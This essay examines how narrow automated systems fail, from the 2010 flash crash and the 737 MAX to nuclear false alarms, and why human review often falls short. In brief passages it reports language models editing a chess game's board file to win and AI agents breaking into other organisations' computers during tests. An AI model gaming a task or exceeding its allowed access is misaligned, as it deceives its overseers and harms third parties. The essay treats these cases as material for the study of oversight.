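In a stock market, many automated loops act on the same prices. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell to almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, a drop of about 9 percent. Most of the fall happened within a few minutes, and prices recovered most of the loss in about 20 more minutes. Some shares briefly traded at one cent and others at $100,000.

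The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, published a joint explanation that September. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company had started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track an index of 500 large companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

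This reselling raised the volume, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose. If other traders resell each of the program's contracts *r* times within a minute, a volume of *V* in one minute leads to 0.09(1 + *r*)*V* in the next. When *r* is above about 10, that is more than *V*, so volume keeps growing. The real market was far more complicated, but the sale took about 20 minutes, compared with more than five hours for an earlier sale of similar size. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange interrupted the fall, and buyers returned.

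CME, which runs the exchange, disputed the emphasis on this one seller. It pointed out that the sales made up less than 9 percent of trading while they lasted, and that more than half of them took place while prices were rising again. In 2015 US prosecutors offered another cause. They charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to trick other traders and their programs. He pleaded guilty the next year. But his program had stopped a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, and Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), found no support for the claim that he caused the crash. They thought the large sale was enough to cause it, because traders were already nervous about Greek debt.

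*The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. It found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. If so, programs that had caused no trouble on Monday behaved the same way on Thursday and contributed to a crash. The two controllers with a gain of 1.2 would lead us to expect this, but it doesn't prove that the market was unstable for that reason. The trigger is still disputed, but there is better evidence that the programs' reactions to one another made the fall faster and deeper.

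### Failures that ordinary testing misses

A program's test score applies to conditions like those of the test. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) explains that developers usually measure accuracy on data held back from training, which assumes that the system will face the same mix of cases in use. Tan and colleagues expect more failures in open surroundings. A cleaning robot in a park, for example, has to handle weather and uneven ground that one in a flat does not.

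The cases that matter most may also be too rare to affect a system's score. Pias and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested programs that predict deaths in hospital, using constructed patients with dangerously abnormal vital signs. The programs failed to recognise 66 percent of these cases. Such a program can still score well on ordinary records, in which most patients survive.

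Conditions can change for a whole fleet at once, as they did for Waymo's taxis when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. If a tenth of 3,000 cars ask for help at the same moment, 70 assistants receive 300 requests. A test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem.

A program can also do well on its target measure while the real aim suffers. A cooling program that only minimised energy use would switch the chillers off. The 83 limits in Luo and colleagues' system represented the rest of what the building's managers wanted. Agreement with doctors, the measure of success in Utah's renewal pilot, is also only a stand-in for the patient's health.

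General-purpose models have more ways to score well on a measure without achieving its aim. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models edited the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. Deep Blue could not have done this, because it could only make legal chess moves. Limits on a special-purpose system's actions prevent much of this cheating, but they don't help if its owners have chosen a bad measure. Robodebt's owners, for example, wanted savings, and every false debt counted as a saving until somebody challenged it.

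Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a system will perform when someone feeds it deliberately misleading inputs. If a system errs on one input in a million, that input will rarely come up by chance, but an opponent who finds it can use it every time. Sarao's cancelled orders were misleading inputs of this kind, as were the plastic sheets around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia.

It is less clear how easily such tricks work outside the laboratory. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested published methods of fooling sign recognition on commercially available cars. Some methods worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, but most did much worse than in the original experiments. One reason was that many of the cars' systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker trying to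 hide a real stop sign has to fool the camera throughout the car's approach. The same memory can help an attacker who displays a false sign, because the camera may need to be fooled only briefly.

### What removing the human added

We can find out how removing a person contributed to a failure by imagining an attentive person back at that step and asking whether the failure would still start and how far it would spread.

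| Case | What would have gone wrong anyway | What automatic action added |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | A sensor gave false readings | The software repeatedly pushed the nose down |
| Robodebt | Officials adopted an unlawful rule | It reached hundreds of thousands of people with few checks |
| Knight Capital | A technician missed one server | Four million trades in 45 minutes |
| 6 May 2010 | A large sale hit a nervous market | The fall took minutes |

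Something close to this experiment happened with the 737 MAX. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the stabiliser, adjusted it by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. The false readings also set off warnings, but the crew could cope with them without the automatic action. The accident therefore depended on the automation, though this flight doesn't establish whether crews in general could be relied on to save the aircraft.

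Robodebt removed the discretion officials had used before, when they averaged a person's income only if there was some reason to think it had been steady. The lawyer quoted by IDM took the Commission's basic message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. This is only partly right, because an official who had to apply the averaging rule to every file would have issued the same unlawful debts, but more slowly. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and the savings never reached the promised level.

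Knight's staff made an ordinary human mistake when they missed a server. Traders without computers also make expensive mistakes, but a person who misreads an order usually sends one wrong order. No group of people could have sent millions of orders in 45 minutes, so automation accounts for nearly all of the loss, apart from whatever the staff added by removing the good code.

Markets crashed long before computers traded. On 28 May 1962, when people still matched orders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, the Dow fell 5.7 percent. The ticker that reported prices ran more than two hours late, so many investors decided whether to sell using outdated prices.

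## Could a narrow automated system cause a catastrophe?

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI, set a far higher threshold for a global catastrophe: at least a million deaths across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. That is almost 3,000 times as many. The argument that special-purpose systems could do harm on this scale has five premises:

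1. Organisations connect automated loops to equipment that can do great harm.
2. The loops act faster than anyone can intervene.
3. Many loops share components or react to one another, so they fail together.
4. People lose the means to take over.
5. Nobody can undo the damage.

If all five are true of the same systems, one fault could do enormous damage before anyone stopped it, even if the systems had no general intelligence or aims of their own.

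### Testing the premises

Automated loops control dangerous equipment such as airliner stabilisers, insulin pumps and the Phalanx gun, but each of these machines can harm only the people near it. Very few devices could kill a million people by themselves. The clearest example is a nuclear arsenal, which no state is known to have put under a machine's sole control. Other equipment could kill that many only in great numbers, or by cutting off something that millions of people need, such as electricity.

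Many loops run too fast for people to intervene, but automatic safeguards can sometimes stop them. In the 2010 market crash, an automatic five-second trading pause interrupted a fall that was too fast for people to stop. Somebody had to install that pause beforehand, though, and most loops have no equivalent for the system as a whole.

Shared components have already caused failures in many places at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed what Microsoft estimated were 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the computers could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time.

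Whether people can take over from an automated system depends on whether its owner has kept manual controls and staff who know how to use them. Ukraine's electricity companies had both in December 2015, when hackers operated the companies' own control systems to switch off the power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. Manual controls and trained staff cost money every year, but they seem useless until they are needed.

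Most of the failures in the previous section did damage that was partly reversible. Australia refunded the Robodebt money, and share prices recovered within minutes in 2010. Deaths are irreversible, and some equipment takes a year or more to replace.

The argument needs all five premises to hold for the same system, which may be rare. If each held for one automated system in five, independently of the others, all five would hold for only one in 3,125. But the premises are not independent. Owners often automate a task because people are too slow for it, and people who stop doing a task get out of practice, so great speed and the loss of human backup tend to occur together. Even one system in 3,125 could be enough to cause a catastrophe, depending on which system it was. Judging the argument therefore requires looking at particular routes to catastrophe.

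### Accidental escalation between automated forces

Suppose two armies station autonomous drones along a border, and each side programs its drones to answer an attack with 1.2 times the force of that attack. Every exchange of fire multiplies the force by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so after ten exchanges it is about 38 times what it was at the start. Two controllers acting on the same error can become unstable in the same way. The two governments would have ten days to stop this escalation if each exchange took a day, but only ten minutes if each took a minute.

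The fighting stops growing when the drones at the border run out. Unless the software can also release reserve weapons, a commander has to decide whether to send more, so the skirmish can't become a war without a human decision. The commander may choose badly, because he knows his side has suffered heavy losses but may not know that a software error started the fighting. Maas and colleagues call escalation inadvertent if it results from mistaken information, and catalytic if a third party provokes it, for example by interfering with one side's systems.

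Leaders have often declined to turn an accident into a war. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and Iran's air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176. People made both mistakes, and neither led to war. Automated return fire would remove leaders' chance to hold back in the first few exchanges, when it is easiest to do so.

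There is little evidence about how automated forces would behave towards each other. In a war game that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems did lead to unintended escalation, but that was a single game with invented forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, complains in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

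The two largest military powers, the United States and China, may have agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version covers only major operations, so it would still allow a border drone to return fire on its own. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, so there is no text to settle which version is right.

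### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a massive Soviet missile attack got into the live warning system of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and appeared on screens at several US command centres. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers found that the satellites and radars had detected no launches.

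The following June, screens at the headquarters of the US bomber force showed two incoming missiles and then, seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers again checked the sensors and found no sign of an attack. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had been putting 2s into messages where there should have been zeros.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, treated the warning as a false alarm because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

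People often cite these cases as proof that a person must stay in the loop, and the arithmetic of rare events partly supports this. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects every real attack but gives one false alarm a year. A false alarm is then about 274 times as likely as an attack on any given day, so a machine that launched on every alarm would almost certainly start a war by mistake. If the machine also waited for a second sensor, which wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000, a confirmed false alarm would occur only about once every 1,000 years, but about one confirmed alarm in five would still be false.

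The second sensor helps that much only if it is independent of the first. In 1979 several command centres saw the same attack because they received the same false data, so their agreement didn't confirm the attack. A machine could have checked the satellites and radars directly, as the officers did in both American cases. Petrov's reasoning would have been harder to automate, because someone would have had to anticipate a warning of an attack too small to be plausible. We also can't be sure that he prevented a war, because if he had passed on the warning, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

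The Soviet Union built a system that came close to removing the human link. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, entered service in 1985, and Russia reportedly still has it. Once somebody had switched it on in a crisis, it checked sensors for the light, tremors, radiation and pressure of nuclear explosions. If it detected an attack and had lost contact with the leadership in the Kremlin, it could send launch orders to the missiles. Maas and colleagues call it semi-automatic because it kept a few human operators. By most accounts they sat in a protected bunker and had the final say.

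Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later argued that the system made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait to see whether a warning is real. This is a serious argument, because the greatest danger in 1983 was a hurried decision based on one sensor. But relying on Perimeter also means leaving the decision to a few people in a bunker, cut off from everyone who might correct a mistake.

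Several nuclear powers have promised that humans will decide on any launch, and none has announced that it wants a machine to decide. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command, records that the United States and China affirmed in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also notes a similar policy by France and Britain. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

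The resolution demands human control over nuclear command systems and urges governments to publish policies that implement it. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. These votes suggest that the six don't want others to define or inspect what human control means. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a general dislike of international rules on AI. The votes don't show that the six plan to automate a launch, since three of them had affirmed human control themselves.

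Other channels for such an agreement are weak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that the leaders' meeting in November produced only modest agreements. In December, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

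Most of the danger would also remain under a promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launches. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely, and only one involves a machine authorising launches or choosing targets. AI could also speed up a conflict until leaders have too little time to think. It could fail in a supporting system, such as an electricity grid or a source of intelligence. It could spread false information during a crisis or help an attacker break into command systems. Cheap autonomous vessels that track nuclear submarines could lead a country to use its nuclear weapons first, for fear of losing them. In these five cases a person would still give the launch order, but with worse information, less time or more reason to be afraid.

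### Many weapons and few people

An attack with 10,000 remotely piloted drones in the air at once needs about 10,000 pilots. Any of them might refuse, make mistakes or tell somebody about the plan. If the drones find their own targets, a much smaller group could prepare and launch them, which leaves fewer people who could refuse to take part.

Maas and colleagues relay an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI. He assumes that a small drone with an explosive charge costs $100, that half the drones succeed, and that delivering them doubles the cost. An attack with 100,000 casualties would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. If every casualty died, killing a million people would take 2 million drones and cost $400 million, less than many governments spend on a single warship.

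Maas and colleagues doubted that such an attack was feasible soon, partly because the industry was so small. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the next decade, but allowed that governments might increase production quickly if they expected a major war. Their point about the industry's size is weaker now, since President Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukraine could make 4 million drones a year.

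Delivery would still be difficult. Small drones fly only a few kilometres or tens of kilometres, so an attacker would have to bring 2 million of them close to the victims unnoticed. People can go indoors, and defenders can use nets, guns and jamming. Ukraine and Russia have used millions of drones against each other and killed far fewer than one person per drone. All this would be harder for a terrorist group than for a state, and Maas and colleagues think it unlikely that such a group could reach a global scale or prepare undetected. An attack with a biological agent might need far fewer drones, but most of the danger would then come from the agent.

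A government that turns autonomous weapons on its own population may be more worrying than one that uses them abroad, because states that want to kill a million foreigners already have nuclear weapons. At home, the government would control the territory, face few defences and have years to act, so it would have little trouble delivering the weapons. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police willing to shoot, and some regimes fell when their troops refused. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide as possibilities that researchers have hardly explored.

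Every version of this route to catastrophe starts with a human deciding to kill. It does not require a malfunction, and a perfectly reliable weapon would make the outcome worse.

### Infrastructure and dependence

On 14 August 2003 the alarm software in an Ohio electricity company's control room stopped working, and for over an hour the operators didn't realise they were losing power lines. As each line failed, its load moved to others. Protective relays, which are simple automatic switches, then disconnected one overloaded line after another across the region. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, most of them in the last few minutes of the cascade.

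Most people who lost power in the blackout had it back within two days, largely because the protective relays kept generators and transformers from burning out. The relays made the blackout wider, but they left engineers with a working grid to restart. Large transformers are usually made to order and can take more than a year to replace, so a control failure that destroyed hundreds of them would be much worse than one that switched them all off. For that to happen, the relays would also have to fail over a wide area, which is unlikely if they are independent of the control software. An attacker who understood the grid could try to cause both failures.

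The danger from gradual dependence can grow without any such moment of failure. Suppose a town's tanks hold enough drinking water for two days, and experienced staff can run the pumps by hand within six hours if the automatic system stops. Over ten years, the water company replaces the manual panels with touchscreens, and those staff retire. Residents notice no change in the service. But restarting the pumps would now take three days, so a failure would leave the town without drinking water for a day.

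People can generally survive the loss of a service if they can restore it before reserves run out. Automation can slow restoration because fewer people know how to do it. Reserves also run out sooner when firms hold smaller stocks to cut costs. After criminals disabled the computers of Ireland's health service in May 2021, hospitals kept operating with paper records but cancelled many appointments during a recovery that took months. Many of the staff had worked with paper records before, which may no longer be true of hospital staff in another twenty years.

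People create this kind of dependence through thousands of small decisions, and it becomes deadly only when something else goes wrong. A failure would probably have to last a long time and affect many countries to kill a million people, which makes this the most speculative route. It is also the easiest to overlook, because each decision saves money and no single one is reckless.

| Route | What the machines could do by themselves | Human choice needed for a catastrophe? | Second failure needed? |
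|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental escalation | Fight until the available weapons run out | Yes, to send more forces | Usually: leaders misunderstand what happened |
| False nuclear alarm | Report an attack that isn't happening | Yes, to order a launch | Yes: the checks also fail |
| Mass attack | Choose and kill individual targets | Yes, to start it | No |
| Infrastructure failure | Cut off power over a large region | No | Yes: protection or recovery also fails |
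| Gradual dependence | Nothing sudden | Yes, many small ones over years | Yes: an outside shock |

### What a narrow system cannot do

The table supports those who doubt that a special-purpose system could cause a catastrophe. Such a system doesn't make plans beyond its task, hide its mistakes or try to stop anyone from switching it off. It can act only through its actuators, so Google's cooling program can waste electricity or overheat a building, but it cannot start a war.

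In 2026, general-purpose agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined one attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A cooling program could not do this by accident, because it can only change settings on equipment its owners have connected to it.

Sceptics are right about the abilities narrow systems lack, but people can supply some of them, such as planning. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, carried out an attack that its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, had planned in detail. Likewise, a weapon that searches for people doesn't need to plan if a government does the planning.

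A machine can also run for too long without resisting being switched off. Knight Capital's trading program would have stopped at once if anyone had disconnected it, but nobody did so in time. A system can act only through its actuators, which is reassuring for a thermostat but not for a system connected to nuclear missiles. An owner can also remove that limit in an afternoon by connecting the same software to something more dangerous.

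### Should governments restrict closed-loop AI?

A person may also be involved between runs of a system, deciding how to change it. This is the idea behind the moratorium that *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* favours. A paperclip machine without feedback cannot adjust itself when it makes too few paperclips, so a person has to improve it, which gives her a chance to ask whether more paperclips are a good idea. A machine with feedback may improve itself without anyone asking that question. The post compares this to nuclear weapons, where an automated "dead hand" is potentially much more dangerous than a system that leaves the final decision to a human.

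The proposal would restrict AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process that includes a person, with the strictest limits on systems that improve themselves or train other AIs. It includes a guess that this would make us perhaps 20 percent safer, but no calculation.

The post lists three problems with its own proposal, besides the difficulty of telling open loops from closed ones. A system can be open-loop in one respect and closed-loop in another, like a language model whose internal settings never change but whose behavior changes with what is in its memory. A closed-loop system might pass for an open-loop one until it is too late to control it. And people will keep improving open-loop systems, which can also make them dangerous.

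The last of these is the most damaging. Robodebt's software never changed its own rule, so people had four years to apply their judgement, and they had evidence that the rule was wrong, but such an opportunity is useful only if people are willing and able to use it. Knight's program and the 737 MAX's software didn't learn from experience either, so the restriction would have covered none of the three.

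One commenter called the proposal a non-starter because it makes AI safer by making it less capable. The author replied that most AI safety policies do this. Another commenter had a better objection, noting that factories have used neural-network control since the mid-1990s. Self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft also use closed-loop optimisation, so a general restriction would cover many existing machines. This commenter argued that lawmakers should begin with the limits engineers already set on such controllers.

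This is a good argument against a ban on feedback, but it doesn't address all the concerns in the post. Limits on a valve work because engineers know which positions are safe. They have no similar list of safe actions for a system that trains its own successor. A narrower rule would distinguish between changing an output within fixed limits and changing the limits or the decision rule. An insulin controller changes the dose all day, so requiring a person to approve each change would defeat its purpose. Requiring the manufacturer to test a new dosing rule before patients use it would be much less burdensome. The US defence department already has a rule of this kind on retesting autonomous weapons.

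## Does a human in the loop prevent these failures?

A person who must approve a machine's actions can stop some of its errors but also adds her own. The better the machine is, the harder it becomes for her to notice its mistakes. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that human review is nevertheless becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argued that people cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty software look acceptable. The evidence supports his argument for many kinds of review, but not all.

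### What a person can add

A person may have evidence that the machine's sensors don't pick up. For example, a pharmacist handing over blood-pressure tablets can see that the customer is too dizzy to stand, but Utah's renewal software cannot.

People can also refuse to go along with a system. Colleen Taylor, who worked on debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to object that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe. The software that applied the averaging rule could not have raised that objection. But the department continued the scheme, so her objection did not protect anyone.

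Even a reviewer who notices nothing slows the system down. If ten reviewers can pass only 300 cases an hour, some of the first people harmed by a faulty rule may complain before the system applies it to everyone else. Waiting also allows time for better evidence to arrive, as Petrov hoped it would during the false alarm of 1983. But delay helps only when the decision can be postponed, because a late correction can make a fast loop unstable.

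Finally, a person can respond in more ways than most machines, which matters because of Ashby's law of requisite variety. Suppose *D* different disturbances can occur, a regulator has *R* possible responses, and different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, there will be at least three outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, each response can deal with at most one disturbance, so at least eight of the 12 will have unacceptable outcomes.

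In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 just after it took off from New York. The autopilot had no setting for landing on a river, but Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson and all 155 people on board survived. He could do this because he could use all the aircraft's controls. A reviewer who can only "approve" or "reject" adds just one response, rejection, to the machine's own. Chin and colleagues' measure of variety also includes how often a system can intervene and whether its decision-making uses all the power it has. By that measure, a reviewer with 12 seconds per case adds very little variety, however resourceful she is.

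### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 1 percent of them wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong decisions, but she also overrides 1 percent of the right ones. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she catches, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overrides, the total error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w* = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149.

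The error rate has risen from 1 percent to 1.49 percent, even though the reviewer accepts 99 percent of the machine's correct decisions. The machine makes so many correct decisions that the 1 percent she wrongly rejects outnumber the errors she catches.

| | Machine alone | Machine and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 100 | 50 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overridden | 0 | 99 |
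| Total errors | 100 | 149 |
| Harm, if every error costs 1 | 100 | 149 |
| Harm, if a machine error costs 100 and a wrong override costs 1 | 10,000 | 5,099 |

The last row gives the opposite answer. Suppose the cases are prescription renewals, where an undetected machine error puts a patient in hospital and a wrong override leads to an unnecessary phone call. The reviewer almost halves the harm, even though she increases the number of mistakes. In this example, she reduces the total harm whenever a machine error does more than about twice as much harm as a wrong override (99/50 = 1.98).

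The reviewer prevents 4,901 units of harm in 10,000 cases, so reviewing every case is worthwhile only if the time each review takes is worth less than preventing about half a unit of harm. The relative harm of different errors can also favour leaving the decision to the machine. If the reviewer wrongly overrides it and holds a ship's fire when a real missile is coming, that may be the most harmful error.

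The same reviewer would reduce the total number of errors if the machine made mistakes more often. With these catch and override rates, she corrects as many errors as she introduces when the machine errs in *w*/(*c* + *w*) = 0.01/0.51, or about 2 percent of cases. An organisation that tested its review process on an early version of the software may therefore find that the process adds more errors than it removes once the software improves.

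### People and AI in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

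The average combines two kinds of task with opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy and people with 55 percent, and together they reached 69 percent. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI's help.

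Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, human approval works worst on tasks that people do poorly, which are the ones organisations have most reason to automate. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, although designers often propose these as remedies.

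These experiments resemble real approval in an important way because a person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. But they mostly measured average performance, which is weak evidence of how well a reviewer would stop one disaster in 100,000 cases. The results also varied widely, and the experiments covered only tasks that researchers chose to study and that people and AI could each do alone.

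### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can make a person miss an event that a machine fails to report or accept a report that is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in 1999 with 80 students in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid recommended an action that reliable gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

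People with military training may be less easily misled by wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 and 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI.

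Training could explain this difference, but the study cannot prove it, because the civilians took the test three years earlier and scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing, compared with 77 percent for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that distrust is more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the number of trials suggests that the comparison included every easier round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer when the AI agreed would count as rejecting good advice.

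AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 percent, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements and abandon 38 right ones. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a right judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. The net loss of nine depends partly on how often the AI in the experiment was wrong, so a more accurate AI might have produced a net gain.

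Human reviewers sometimes leave an AI's errors uncorrected because fixing them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Boredom can make human monitors miss rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about a sixth of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. In 2018 a driver monitoring a self-driving Uber test car was looking away from the road shortly before the car killed a pedestrian.

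Better displays do not necessarily solve these problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking AI agents' work that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. The added confidence may make overseers harder to correct when they are wrong.

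*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks. A volunteer who mislabels an aircraft on a screen harms nobody, and she doesn't do the job for years. Real operators may be more careful because the stakes are higher, but years of routine may also make them less careful.

### Oversight and the loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes factories and power plants where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machinery and take over when something went wrong. Practiced operators bring a process smoothly to a new setting, but their sense of how strongly to react, and when, fades over years without use. When they suddenly have to take over, they may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth, like an automatic controller with too much gain. By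 then something has usually gone wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual.

Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. The owner installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet expects the operator to judge whether its decisions are right. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic controller may mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned from manual control, which the next generation would never acquire.

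A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that the loss of skill can be quick. Experienced doctors at four centres had begun using AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the large bowel with a camera. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

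Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to agents built on general-purpose models, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can check them, so she starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a program is correct because it passed its tests. Since she now approves work she used to do, she gets less practice at the skills she needs to judge it.

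They add that her approvals may also affect the agent. Developers often train models on human feedback. If they treat each approval as a sign of good work, training will favour whatever people approve, including confident summaries that are easy to skim. People scrutinise these summaries even less, so the next round of approvals is a worse guide to quality.

There is better evidence for the loss of skill than for this feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues describe only as potential. The loop requires someone to use the approvals to change the system, so it cannot arise with a thermostat, but it might with a special-purpose AI system. Doctronic's founder said the company could tune its renewal software after doctors judged it too cautious, and tired doctors might make that judgement too often.

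One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine gives its user results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions, often partway through a long plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn. Some of the paper's evidence also comes from users' own reports and from recordings of brain activity while people wrote essays, a task rather different from supervising a machine.

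The paper proposes more than twenty remedies in six groups. A bank whose officer approves loans could use them as follows.

| Type of remedy | Example in a loan office |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The officer records her own decision before she sees the software's |
| Decision design | The software checks routine details and leaves her the difficult judgements |
| Behavioural monitoring | The bank plants known errors and counts how many she catches |
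| Training and exercises | She regularly decides applications without the software |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes breaks and rotates to other work |
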